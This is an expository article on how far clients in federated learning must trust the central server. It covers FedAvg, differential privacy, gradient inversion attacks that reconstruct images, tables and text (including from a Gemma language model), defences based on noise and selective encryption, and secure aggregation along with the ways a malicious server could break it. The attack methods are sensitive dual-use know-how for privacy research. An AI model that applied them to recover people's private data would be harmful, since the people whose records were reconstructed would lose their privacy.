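# Trust in the central server in federated learning

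## What the server does and what a client can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a better model and sends that back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading any of it. According to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Google has since used federated learning for its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple for Siri, while groups of hospitals have trained models on medical records and groups of banks on payment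 data.

The data stay on the clients, but everything else passes through the server. McMahan and colleagues conceded from the start that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". How much clients must trust the server, and what they must trust it to do, depends on what they exchange with it in a round of training.

### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a typical round into five steps. The server first picks the clients that will take part. If the clients are phones, it picks from those that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model makes fewer errors on those data. Each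 then sends the server an update, which is either a gradient (the direction and rate at which the error changes at the current parameters) or the total change in the parameters after several steps of local training. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the shared model and begins again. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's phone system, in which the server ignores devices that fail to report in time.

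The formula that turns many updates into one change to the model is the aggregation rule. The standard one is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Suppose that client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, that all the clients in the round have $n$ examples between them, that $w_t$ is the current model and that $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model client $k$ ends up with after local training. The new shared model is then

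$$w_{t+1} \;=\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k \;=\; w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t .$$

Averaging the clients' models is the same as averaging their changes because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one. Suppose three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates to some parameter are 2, 0 and 1. The parameter moves by 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. If the clients had equal amounts of data, it would move by 1. The server never sees a client's examples, so it cannot count them, and a client learns $n$ only if the server's operator discloses it.

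If every client computes one gradient on all its data, FedAvg is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on all the clients' data combined. Taking more local steps breaks that equivalence but greatly reduces traffic. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. However, averaging separately trained neural networks doesn't work in general. The same researchers trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. The average of two networks was bad if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. The clients in a round therefore need a common starting point, which the server provides.

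### Phones and institutions

There are two kinds of federation, called cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device federation consists of phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues put the usual population at a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, so a given phone will probably take part at most once. A cross-silo federation consists of organisations, typically between 2 and 100, and most of them take part in every round.

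Google's figures for a Japanese keyboard model show how little a phone can influence its own participation. Training took 38 days and 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 devices in each round. Daly and colleagues counted 35.5 million devices that were available during that time, of which only 8.5 million contributed. Another 6.5 million received work but never finished it, and the server never contacted the other 20.5 million. This had an innocent explanation, since phones that were available often, or when few others were, had a better chance of selection. But the server made the selection, and a phone that it passed over could not find out why.

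A hospital is better placed than a phone because it receives hundreds of successive models rather than one. It also usually knows its partners, has signed an agreement with them and can contact them. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out that direct connections between clients are easier to set up among institutions than among phones. Phones communicate only with the server, and Avent and colleagues see no clear way for them to establish secure channels among themselves without its help. They add that phones must also rely on the server to assemble each round's participants fairly. A dishonest server could fill the round with fake clients, called a Sybil attack. A phone in the Japanese federation had no way to verify that the other 6,499 participants existed.

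Institutions are at a disadvantage in at least one respect, because a single bad client can do great damage among five hospitals but may be insignificant among millions of phones.

### Who might misbehave

Researchers distinguish two kinds of untrustworthy server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn about clients' data from what it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an attacker who can store and study everything that reaches the server but cannot change the code that runs on it. A malicious server can also break the protocol. It can choose participants to suit its own purposes, change the updates or the model, or plant hidden behaviour in the model, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *DIST-FL*. A defence that works against an honest-but-curious server may give no protection against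 a malicious one.

Clients can misbehave too. A client that may send arbitrary updates, whether because of a fault or on purpose, is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. Some attackers want to ruin the model, while others want to add a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only on a few chosen inputs. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right.

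Against curious readers of the model, though not against Byzantine clients in general, there is a well-developed mathematical protection. Differential privacy limits how much an output can depend on any one client. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two collections of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in whether one client's data are present, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

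$$P(M(D) \in S) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta .$$

When both parameters are small, someone who studies the finished model can hardly tell whether a particular client took part. The server usually achieves this by shrinking any update that exceeds a maximum length, combining the updates, and adding random noise in proportion to that maximum. This protects clients from outsiders and from each other, but not from the server, which sees the updates before it adds the noise. If the server skips the noise, the method protects nobody. Google has trained more than thirty Gboard language models with this kind of guarantee, and Daly and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes an honest server.

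Clients can avoid having to trust the server by adding noise themselves before they send anything. This reduces accuracy, because each client's noise must be large enough to hide that client alone. Zhang, Nakada and Zhang (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, worked out how much accuracy is lost in a simple task, estimating an average when only a few of its components are nonzero. With an untrusted server, the best achievable error still grows in proportion to the total number of components. They conclude that accurate estimates are impossible once that number is comparable to the number of data points, and they use a trusted server for the rest of their methods.

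### What each party sees and controls

The table below adapts the threat models of Avent and colleagues to a plain federation, which doesn't encrypt the updates or use special hardware. "Outsider" means someone who can only use the finished model.

| | Sees | Controls | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Every update, in every round; every version of the model | Who takes part; the model it sends out; the aggregation rule and the weights; which updates count | Clients' data; whether a client really trained on them |
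| Client | Its own data and update; the model it receives in rounds it joins | Its data, its update, whether it stays | Other clients' updates; the rule the server applied; who took part and whose updates counted |
| Outsider | The finished model, either its parameters or only its answers | The inputs it gives the model | All updates and all intermediate models |

The engineers who commissioned the training see more than an outsider but less than the server. They may see many versions of the model from several training runs, and the system's designers decide how much they see.

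A client can inspect the parameters of every model it receives and test the model on its own data. It can change its own update before sending it, or leave. The owner of a phone can, with effort, examine the software on the device and watch what it transmits. These checks and choices concern only the client's own end of the connection. An institution may also have a list of its partners and a contract that names FedAvg as the rule, but it cannot tell from either document which updates went into a particular model. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) take it as a basic assumption that honest clients cannot observe each other's contributions.

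### Why the returned model does not reveal the rule

A client knows what it sent and sees how the model changed, so it might be able to check the server's arithmetic.

In a simple example, three clients with equal amounts of data each send an update for one parameter. One client sends 2 and then sees that the parameter has moved by 1. FedAvg would produce this result if the other two clients had sent 0 and 1, because the mean of 2, 0 and 1 is 1. The median, or middle value, would also be 1 if they had sent 1 and −50. In that case, the client could have sent 300 with the same effect, because its update mattered only in being larger than 1. The server's operator could also have ignored all three updates and made the number up.

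More data of the same sort does not help the client check whether the server took the mean. If the client sent $u$ and saw the model move by $a$, the result is consistent with the mean whenever the other two clients' updates add up to $3a - u$. Here that sum is 1, so the updates could be 0 and 1, or 40 and −39. A model with a million parameters gives the client a million such equations, but each has its own two unknowns, or $K-1$ unknowns with $K$ clients. Later rounds add new unknowns along with new equations, because every client trains again from a different starting point. If the clients have unequal amounts of data, the weights in the mean are unknown as well.

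A client that has some idea of what normal updates look like can do slightly better. Suppose it sends 300 instead of 2, and the others again send 0 and 1. The mean would move the parameter by about 100, the median by 1. A movement of 1 would be compatible with averaging only if the other two updates added up to −297, which a hospital might reasonably consider implausible. So in a small federation a client can sometimes detect that something is reducing its influence, but not what is doing so or whether the other clients are treated the same way. A malicious server could also average honestly whenever a suspicious update arrives, then return to its own rule. The test is awkward too, because a good filter should reject an update of 300. A phone that takes part only once can't run the test at all, since it has no second result to compare with the first.

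With only two clients, a client that assumes the server uses FedAvg can calculate the other's update exactly. If it sent 2 and the parameter moved by 1, the other sent 0. This compromises the other client's privacy without verifying that the server used FedAvg.

A client can also test the model on its own data, but the score is hard to interpret. A bad score might mean that the server discarded the client's update, or equally that the client's data are unlike everyone else's and an honest average serves the majority. Such differences are normal in federated learning, and McMahan and colleagues allow for clients whose local error is an arbitrarily bad guide to the error over all the data. A good score is not much more informative, because a backdoor is meant to leave performance on ordinary examples intact.

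### Confidentiality, integrity and the conflict between them

Clients therefore trust the server not to exploit their updates (confidentiality), and to combine those updates properly and keep bad ones out (integrity).

Confidentiality is at risk because each update is computed from a client's data. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker may be able to infer from updates whether a certain record was in that data, or whether the data have some general property, such as the presence of a disease. In some circumstances, an attacker can even reconstruct the training examples. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies reconstruction by an honest-but-curious attacker who knows the model, the gradients and, as a worst case, the correct labels of the examples. The server already has the model and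 the gradients, and earlier research cited in that paper showed that recovering the labels is feasible too. A client could not tell from the model the server returns whether the server had attempted such an attack.

A breach of integrity affects the returned model, but not in a way that a client can interpret. The server could give some clients more weight than their data justify, drop others or change what they sent. Kasyap and colleagues also consider a server that colludes with malicious clients and favours their updates over honest ones. Sometimes the choice of participants is enough to damage the model, even if the server falsifies no updates and averages them correctly. Wu and colleagues set up 100 clients to train an image classifier, 30 of which held pictures of trucks. Each round was supposed to draw 50 clients at random from all 100. When the attacker excluded 25 of the truck clients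 and drew from the remaining 75, the model became poor at recognising trucks.

If the server faithfully averages every update it receives, a single Byzantine client can still move the model anywhere. For example, if three clients send 2, 1 and −50, the mean is about −15.7. Clients therefore need the server to choose which updates to use, but a server that can do this can also discard honest updates, by mistake or deliberately.

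The obvious remedy would be for the server to prove that it applied the agreed rule, but the client's limited view makes this difficult. Avent and colleagues point out that such a proof would have to cover other clients' inputs, and that it is hard to construct one that a client has reason to trust. In 2024 Daly and colleagues wrote that existing systems offered few ways to verify what happens on the server, and Google acknowledged in a later paper that device owners could not check this in its earlier phone system.

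Confidentiality and integrity also seem to conflict. Because the data never leave the clients, the updates are nearly all the evidence the server has about which clients are honest. Most filters compare the updates with one another, so the server needs to see them individually, but individual updates expose the data. Suppose the clients use cryptography to show the server only the total, which in the example is −47. The server could not take a median or tell whether one client had sent −50 or all three had sent something close to −16. It would have roughly as little information about the individual updates as a client does now. Avent and colleagues described this tension between privacy and robustness as an open research problem in 2019, and it remains. In September 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues proposed a system that lets clients verify that the server filtered and combined the updates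 correctly, but the server still receives every update in readable form. They set aside confidentiality towards the server because they consider solving all three problems (bad clients, a prying server and a cheating one) too much for one article.

A server could in principle find the outlier among updates it cannot read, because cryptography allows a computer to compare two numbers without learning either. But even one such comparison takes a relatively large amount of computation, because the computer has to go through the same steps whatever the numbers are, or the steps would reveal them. This adds up, since many filters sort or compare updates repeatedly and a model may have millions of parameters.

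## Reconstructing a client's data from its update

An honest-but-curious server has the model it sent to a client and the update the client returned. The client computed the update from its examples using formulas the server also knows, so the server may be able to work backwards from the update to the examples, in the easiest case with a single division. Researchers call this a data reconstruction attack, or gradient inversion.

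### One example, one division

The easiest case involves a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives all of the layer's inputs. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ turns an input $x$ into the number $a = w \cdot x + b$. Let $\delta$ be the rate at which the model's error $\ell$ changes as $a$ changes. Raising the bias slightly raises $a$ by the same amount, while raising a weight slightly raises $a$ by that amount times the matching input. The gradients are therefore

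$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta\, x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial w}{\partial \ell / \partial b}.$$

The update contains both the weight gradient and the bias gradient. If the input is (0.2, 0.7) and the bias gradient is −0.5, the weight gradient is (−0.1, −0.35). The server divides −0.1 and −0.35 by −0.5 to recover the input exactly. It doesn't need to know the label or what the data look like.

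If the layer is the first in the network, the server now has the client's example. If the layer comes later, the server has only the earlier layers' output and must still reconstruct the image or record from it. The division fails when the bias gradient is zero. This happens often in networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative values of $a$ with zero, because a neuron's gradients are zero for any example that makes its $a$ negative. But a layer usually has hundreds of neurons, and the server needs only one with a nonzero bias gradient.

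### Why a batch is harder

Clients normally average their gradients over a batch of examples. If example $i$ has input $x_i$ and contributes $\delta_i$ to the neuron's bias gradient, the same division gives

$$\frac{\sum_i \delta_i\, x_i}{\sum_i \delta_i}.$$

If the client averages the gradients of the example above with those of a second example, with input (0.8, 0.1) and bias gradient −1.5, the average bias gradient is −1 and the average weight gradient is (−0.65, −0.25). The division then gives (0.65, 0.25), a mixture of one quarter of the first input and three quarters of the second.

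Another neuron will respond differently to the two examples and mix them in other proportions. If its two bias gradients are equal, the division returns the midpoint, (0.5, 0.4). Both mixtures and both inputs lie on one straight line, where the two coordinates of each point add up to 0.9. The server can draw this line from the two different mixtures, but it can't determine where on the line the inputs are.

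The same holds for larger batches. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the proportions always add up to one, which confines a batch of $B$ examples to a flat space of at most $B-1$ dimensions. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers, but a server that knows the space containing a batch of 32 such images needs only 31 numbers to locate each one. This works only if the layer has enough active neurons and the batch has fewer examples than each example has numbers. Three examples of two numbers each, for instance, would generally span the whole plane, so knowing the space would not help the server locate them.

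Labels are often easier to recover than inputs. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and the model turns their outputs into probabilities. The bias gradient for each class is the probability the model gave that class, minus one if the class is correct. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The bias gradients are then 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the negative value identifies the correct class. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) explain in *Federated Art Chase* that in a batch, a negative entry still proves that the class is present, but a positive one doesn't prove that it is absent. If the classes are diagnoses, the labels may be the most sensitive part of the data.

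### Two ways to separate the examples

The older approach is gradient matching. The server starts with random dummy data, computes the gradient those data would have produced, and adjusts the data until that gradient resembles the client's gradient $g$. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced it in 2019 in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, with dummy inputs $x'$ and dummy labels $y'$ that minimise

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x', y') - g \big\rVert^2 ,$$

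where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ for the average error over the batch. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues made two changes in *Inverting Gradients*. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths, and they penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels, since photographs are mostly smooth. Gradient matching works in principle on any model that the server can run. In practice the search can get stuck on wrong answers, and every extra example in the batch adds thousands of unknowns.

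In subspace methods, the server uses the geometry above to compute the low-dimensional space that must contain the inputs, then searches for them within it. This shrinks the search considerably, but it requires a suitable layer and a small enough batch. Most of the recent progress has come from these methods or from combining the two approaches.

### Recent attacks

Bouros and Liavas combined gradient matching with a penalty on candidate images that stray from the computed space, and they penalised the images' representations in later layers in the same way. They scored the results by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical. Gu and colleagues count an image as protected at 0.3 or above. On a network of three fully connected layers and a batch of 128 small photographs, one version of the new attack scored 0.09, against 0.41 for *Inverting Gradients*. With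 256 photographs it scored 0.33. On CIFAR-10, every method they tried failed on a batch of 256.

These photograph results come from a network with a variant of ReLU that always lets some signal through. With ordinary ReLU, ten or fewer neurons in the second layer were active, which was too few to compute the space there. The new attack then scored 0.66 on the batch of 128. Ordinary ReLU still did not protect the data, because a 2023 attack that uses only one layer scored a better 0.28 on the same task.

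An attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size to reconstruct a client's data. Without noise, the server can usually infer it from the rank of a weight gradient, and guessing too high does little harm. When Bouros and Liavas assumed 32 images instead of the true 16, the score of one version of the attack on CIFAR-10 improved from 0.16 to 0.03, largely because some of the original 16 reconstructions had been duplicates. The score covers only the best 16 reconstructions, which an attacker would have to pick out from the 32.

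Having the labels can make a bigger difference to the attack. On VGG-16, an image network with many layers before its fully connected layers, the attack recovers only the representation that enters the fully connected layers. For a batch of 64 images, one version of the attack reached a similarity of 0.99 with the true representations (1 is perfect) when it had the labels and 0.79 when it didn't.

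Reconstructing text is a different problem because text consists of discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token as a vector and multiplies the vectors by several weight matrices. The gradient of one of these matrices has a rank no higher than the number of tokens in the batch. If the vectors have 1,000 components and the batch contains 128 tokens, the server can use the gradient to compute a 128-dimensional space that contains all the batch's token vectors. DAGER, a 2024 attack, tested whether each vocabulary token's vector lay in that space. Slight inaccuracies in the gradient ruin the test because it is pass-or-fail.

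*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a gradual search. The attack starts from random vectors, moves them closer to the space in up to 15 layers at once, and then picks the nearest tokens. In models that generate text, a token's representation depends only on the tokens before it, so the attacker can work through a text one token at a time. The attack was tested on a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open language model. It recovered 99% of the tokens from the gradient of a single 16-token text, and 92% from a batch of eight such texts, as measured by ROUGE-1, a standard measure of overlap. DAGER recovered 94% and 86%.

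Models that read a whole text at once, which companies use for search and classification, are harder to attack because every token affects all the others. TIGER still recovered 60% of the tokens from a batch of sixteen 16-token texts, though often in the wrong order. The attacker needs to know the number of texts and the length of each, but doesn't need the labels. The assumption behind the attack also fails once the batch contains as many tokens as the vectors have components.

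So far the client has sent a single gradient. Under FedAvg it usually takes many local steps, and the server receives only their sum:

$$w_0 - w_T = \eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} g_\tau ,$$

where $w_0$ is the model the client received, $w_T$ the model after $T$ steps, $\eta$ the step size and $g_\tau$ the gradient at step $\tau$. The client computed each gradient at different parameters and often on different examples. Even the true images would not reproduce this sum at $w_0$, so ordinary gradient matching aims at the wrong target. The server could simulate the client's whole training run for each candidate batch, but that is expensive. A method from 2023, SME, looks instead for one stand-in model on the straight line between $w_0$ and $w_T$, at which a single gradient comes close to the average of all of them.

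In *NL-SME* (2025, revised 2026), Xia, Yu and colleagues let the stand-in model leave that line, at a penalty, and averaged the gradients at two points on either side of it. In their main test, a client trained on 50 small colour images for 100 steps. Matching at the starting model reconstructed the images with a typical pixel error of about 18% of the full brightness range. SME reduced this to about 8% and NL-SME to about 5%. After 250 steps, the errors were about 25%, 12% and 6%. An attack took 25 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Local steps therefore hide less than the failure of the simplest attack suggests. However, Xia and colleagues gave the attacker the correct labels, the number of images, the batch size, the step size and the number of steps, and most of their models were untrained.

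In all these experiments, the researchers could compare the result with the original, which a real attacker cannot do. This hardly matters for photographs or text, because a person can see whether a reconstruction makes sense, but a wrong age and income look as plausible as the right ones. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on tables of numbers in which the server can verify its results without the original. Each ReLU neuron divides the possible inputs into an active and an inactive side. By comparing neurons with parallel boundaries, the server narrows down where each record lies, and an algebraic test confirms when exactly one record lies between two boundaries. The server then recovers that record exactly, together with the value the model was supposed to predict. In an illustration with three records, this took four rounds, compared with six for an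 earlier attack that had no such test.

However, the server must choose the model's weights itself to place the boundaries, which makes it malicious rather than merely curious. Diana and colleagues note that exact attacks by a server that follows the protocol require a batch smaller than the number of input features. Such batches are common for images, which have thousands of pixels, but rare for tables with a few dozen columns.

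| Attack | What the client sends | What the attacker must know | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace constraints (Bouros and Liavas) | One gradient from 16–256 images | Approximate batch size; labels help greatly on VGG-16 | Has fully connected layers with enough active neurons |
| TIGER (Kalikman and colleagues) | One gradient from 1–16 short texts | Number and length of the texts | Transformer with vectors longer than the number of tokens |
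| NL-SME (Xia and colleagues) | Result of 5–250 local steps | Labels, number of images and all training settings | Small image models, mostly untrained |
| Verifiable attack (Diana and colleagues) | One gradient per round, over several rounds | Range of each input; must also set the weights | Starts with a fully connected ReLU layer |

### The case that real updates leak less

Huang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the reported strength of gradient inversion depends heavily on assumptions that favour the attacker, such as known labels, small batches and access to statistics that some networks keep about their training data. Several later experiments support this argument.

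Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a common arrangement, in which ten clients retrained only the last layer (about 1.3% of the parameters) of an image model that was already good at recognising sketches. From one client's update on five drawings, a simulated server recovered all the labels, but only with a narrow range of attack settings. It recovered much less of the drawings themselves. The reconstructions averaged 0.13 on SSIM, a scale on which 1 means identical images and values near 0 mean little resemblance. They looked like typical members of each class rather than what the client had drawn. When the server saw only the average over five or ten clients, it got 75% of the label counts right, less than the 80% it would have got by assuming that every class was equally common.

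Training the model also seems to make a client's data harder to reconstruct. Xia and colleagues ran six attacks on a small model at different stages of training, and all six did worse after 20 rounds than at the start, probably because a better model makes smaller errors and so produces smaller gradients. They tested only one client in one training run.

Updates can look safe when tested only against older attacks and still be vulnerable to newer ones. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, attacked undefended updates computed from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Although their network used an activation function that makes inversion easier, three older attacks reached an SSIM of only 0.04 to 0.11. CI-Net, a newer attack that uses a generative network to produce the candidate images, reached 0.65, and an attack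 based on a diffusion model reached 0.39.

As the sceptics point out, none of these studies reconstructed clear images when a well-trained model, a large batch and many local steps were combined. This suggests that a phone that takes part once, late in training, is at less risk. A hospital that takes part in every round is less protected, because the server also has its update from the first round, when the model may have been untrained. Training does not protect text in the same way, since the Gemma model that Kalikman and colleagues attacked was fully trained. A server can also store updates, so later attacks may reconstruct data that today's attacks cannot.

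### What noise achieves and what it costs

The simplest ways for a client to disguise its update are to add random noise or set most entries to zero (pruning). Ren and Zhang tested both on CIFAR-10, again with a network that is easy to invert. The last two columns below give the SSIM of the reconstructed images, where lower is better for the client.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Older gradient-matching attack (IG) | CI-Net |
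|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Weak noise (0.001) | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Stronger noise (0.004) | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| NODE | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Pruning reduced accuracy only a little and stopped the older attack, but it hardly affected CI-Net. The weak noise lowered accuracy by four percentage points and stopped neither attack. The stronger noise reduced CI-Net's score to 0.29 but lowered accuracy by six points. On chest X-rays, the stronger noise also lowered accuracy by about six points, and CI-Net's score fell from 0.95 to 0.18.

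NODE, Ren and Zhang's own proposal, adds noise only at right angles to the gradient and in proportion to the gradient's length, so the update keeps part of its original direction. This scaling avoids a problem with ordinary noise, which stays equally strong as the gradients shrink and eventually overwhelms them. Ren and Zhang argue that NODE can match the differential privacy of ordinary noise, but only by assuming that no single example's gradient is much longer than the average gradient. That assumption may well fail late in training, when large gradients from different examples can cancel out. The five attacks they tried all predate NODE, so none was designed to get around it.

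The amount of noise a client needs depends on the model. In Bouros and Liavas's tests with batches of 32, some images from the three-layer network remained recognisable until the noise was about as strong as the gradient. For VGG-16, some were still recognisable when the noise had roughly 30 times the gradient's power. They caution that even these levels may correspond to weak guarantees of differential privacy, and they did not measure the effect on accuracy. Xia and colleagues, who did not measure it either, found that light noise barely affected the images NL-SME produced, but heavy noise made them much worse.

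The trade-off between privacy and accuracy may be milder for text. Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with different amounts of noise and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy hardly changed until the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01. Noise of 0.00001 was enough to reduce DAGER's recovery to zero, but TIGER still recovered 97% of the tokens in a single text at that level, and 71% at 0.001. With eight texts in the batch, TIGER's recovery at 0.001 fell to 19%. Kalikman and colleagues didn't run the attack with noise between 0.001 and 0.01, where some level may protect clients with almost no loss of accuracy.

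### Encrypting part of the update

Homomorphic encryption avoids the loss of accuracy altogether, because the server can add up encrypted numbers without being able to read them, and the total is the same as without encryption. According to Gu and colleagues, encrypting everything can increase computation and traffic by a factor of 10 to 100, which is too much for many phones. They therefore studied selective encryption, in which the client encrypts only the entries that would help an attacker most and sends the rest unencrypted.

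The best general rule Gu and colleagues found was to encrypt the entries with the largest absolute values. This rule also took the least computation, because the client has already computed the entries and can rank them in almost no time. Ranking them by how strongly they respond to changes in the input took almost an hour for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and usually worked less well against attacks that match gradients. Against *Inverting Gradients*, encrypting the largest 20% of entries was enough to push the reconstructed images past the 0.3 threshold. Against LAMP, a gradient-matching attack on text, the client had to encrypt between 10% and 40%, depending on the model. Choosing entries by their place in the network was less successful. In GPT-2, an early language model, Gu and colleagues encrypted all of the attention layers, which made up 23% of the entries, but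 LAMP still recovered 71% of the words.

Gu and colleagues tested only a handful of images and sentences, each in a batch of one. This is the easiest case for the attacker, so larger batches may need less encryption. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and the share of the update that must be encrypted depends on the attack. Encrypting 1% was enough to stop DAGER, but it may not stop TIGER, which easily tolerates noise that makes DAGER fail. Gu and colleagues could not test TIGER because it did not yet exist.

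## Secure aggregation and a server that breaks the protocol

A server that runs FedAvg needs only the total of the updates, so clients can hide everything else. In secure aggregation, each client disguises its update with random numbers that cancel out when the server adds up the messages. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google designed the most influential version in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). With about 1,000 phones and a million numbers per update, each phone's traffic grows by a factor of 1.73, far less than if the whole update were homomorphically encrypted.

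### Masks that cancel out

Suppose three clients have the updates 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 7, clients 1 and 3 on −2, and clients 2 and 3 on 10.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | + 7 + (−2) | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | − 7 + 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | − (−2) − 10 | −4 |
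| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 8, 8 and −4, which add up to 12, the same as the original updates. If client $u$ has the update $x_u$ and shares the mask $s_{u,v}$ with client $v$, it sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R .$$

The numbers wrap around at some large value $R$, like hours on a clock. A small mask, such as 7, would give the server a rough idea of the update. If the mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $R-1$, so is the masked update, which then reveals nothing by itself.

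An update may contain millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask value. Exchanging that many values with every other client would take far too much traffic. Each pair of clients instead agrees on a short number called a seed. Both clients feed it into the same pseudorandom generator, a program that expands the seed into a long list of random-looking numbers.

Phones can communicate only through the server, so they use Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on the seed while the server reads their messages. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. One phone picks the private key 7, computes 5⁷ and publishes the remainder after division by 23, which is 17. Another picks 3 and publishes 10. The first phone raises 10 to the power of 7, the second raises 17 to the power of 3, and both get the remainder 14 after dividing by 23. The server sees 17 and 10 but neither private key. With numbers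 this small, it could find the keys by trying every possibility, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough to find them.

### Clients that drop out

If client 3 loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the server has only the other two masked updates, 8 and 8. They add up to 16, but the two updates without masks add up to 8. The extra 8 comes from client 3's masks, −2 and 10, which no longer cancel.

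To prepare for this, every client splits its private key into shares at the start and sends one to each of the other clients, encrypted so that the server cannot read it. Any $t$ shares can restore the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. For $t = 2$, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share a point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line, but a line through only one known point could cross the axis at any height. When client 3 drops out, the others send the server their shares of its key, and the server recomputes the masks and removes them.

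This creates a new danger, because client 3's message may only be late. If −4 arrives after the server has worked out the masks, the server can calculate −4 − 2 + 10 = 4 and read the update. Every client therefore adds a personal mask that no other client knows, and hands out secret shares of it too. If client 3's personal mask is 20, its late message is 16, and removing the other masks leaves 24 instead of 4. For each client, the server may ask for shares of the key if the client has dropped out, or of the personal mask if it has not, and honest clients never provide both.

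A malicious server could still tell some clients that client 3 had dropped out and others that it hadn't, then collect both sets of shares. It could then work out the total with client 3, which is 12, and the total without it, which is 8. The difference, 4, is client 3's update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this in a stricter version of their protocol, in which clients sign the list of survivors they received and check one another's signatures before releasing any shares. Wu and colleagues describe the same attack on servers that average updates inside protected hardware, where the operator reruns the calculation with one client missing.

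Dropouts slow the server down. In a simulation with 1,000 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, each client needed 1.7 seconds of computation. The server needed about five seconds when every client stayed, but almost seven minutes when 30% dropped out.

### What the protocol guarantees

If the server follows the protocol, it learns the total of at least $t$ updates and nothing else about them. With a phone keyboard, for example, the server might learn that somebody in the round typed a certain word, but not who. The protocol doesn't guarantee that the total is correct, since a client can submit double its true values.

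The stricter version keeps this guarantee against a malicious server on two conditions. One is that the server controls only a limited number of clients. If $t$ is more than two thirds of the clients, the server can control just under a third of them. With five hospitals, $t$ would be four, so the server could collude with one hospital and still see only a total that included at least three honest ones.

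The other condition is a trustworthy registry that ties every public key to a client. Without one, the server can pose as clients 2 and 3 when it talks to client 1. It then agrees on the masks 7 and −2 with client 1 and can remove them from client 1's message. The personal mask doesn't help, because the server also receives the shares of that mask that client 1 meant for clients 2 and 3.

### A server that chooses the participants

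If the server controls clients 2 and 3, it can work out client 1's update without breaking any cryptography. It knows their updates, 5 and 4, and subtracts them from the total, 12, to get 3. No protocol that reveals the total can prevent this. *An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that tolerates collusion between the server and all but two of the clients, the most that any such system can achieve. Clients also stop if they detect that they are alone in a round. But a single fake client is enough to pass that check, and Yang and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol.

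A phone therefore cannot check whether the limit on controlled clients is met. The server decides who takes part, and a registry only confirms that each key belongs to a registered client, which may be a program run by the server's operator. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes how a malicious server could register many fake clients and choose enough of them for a round to isolate the real ones.

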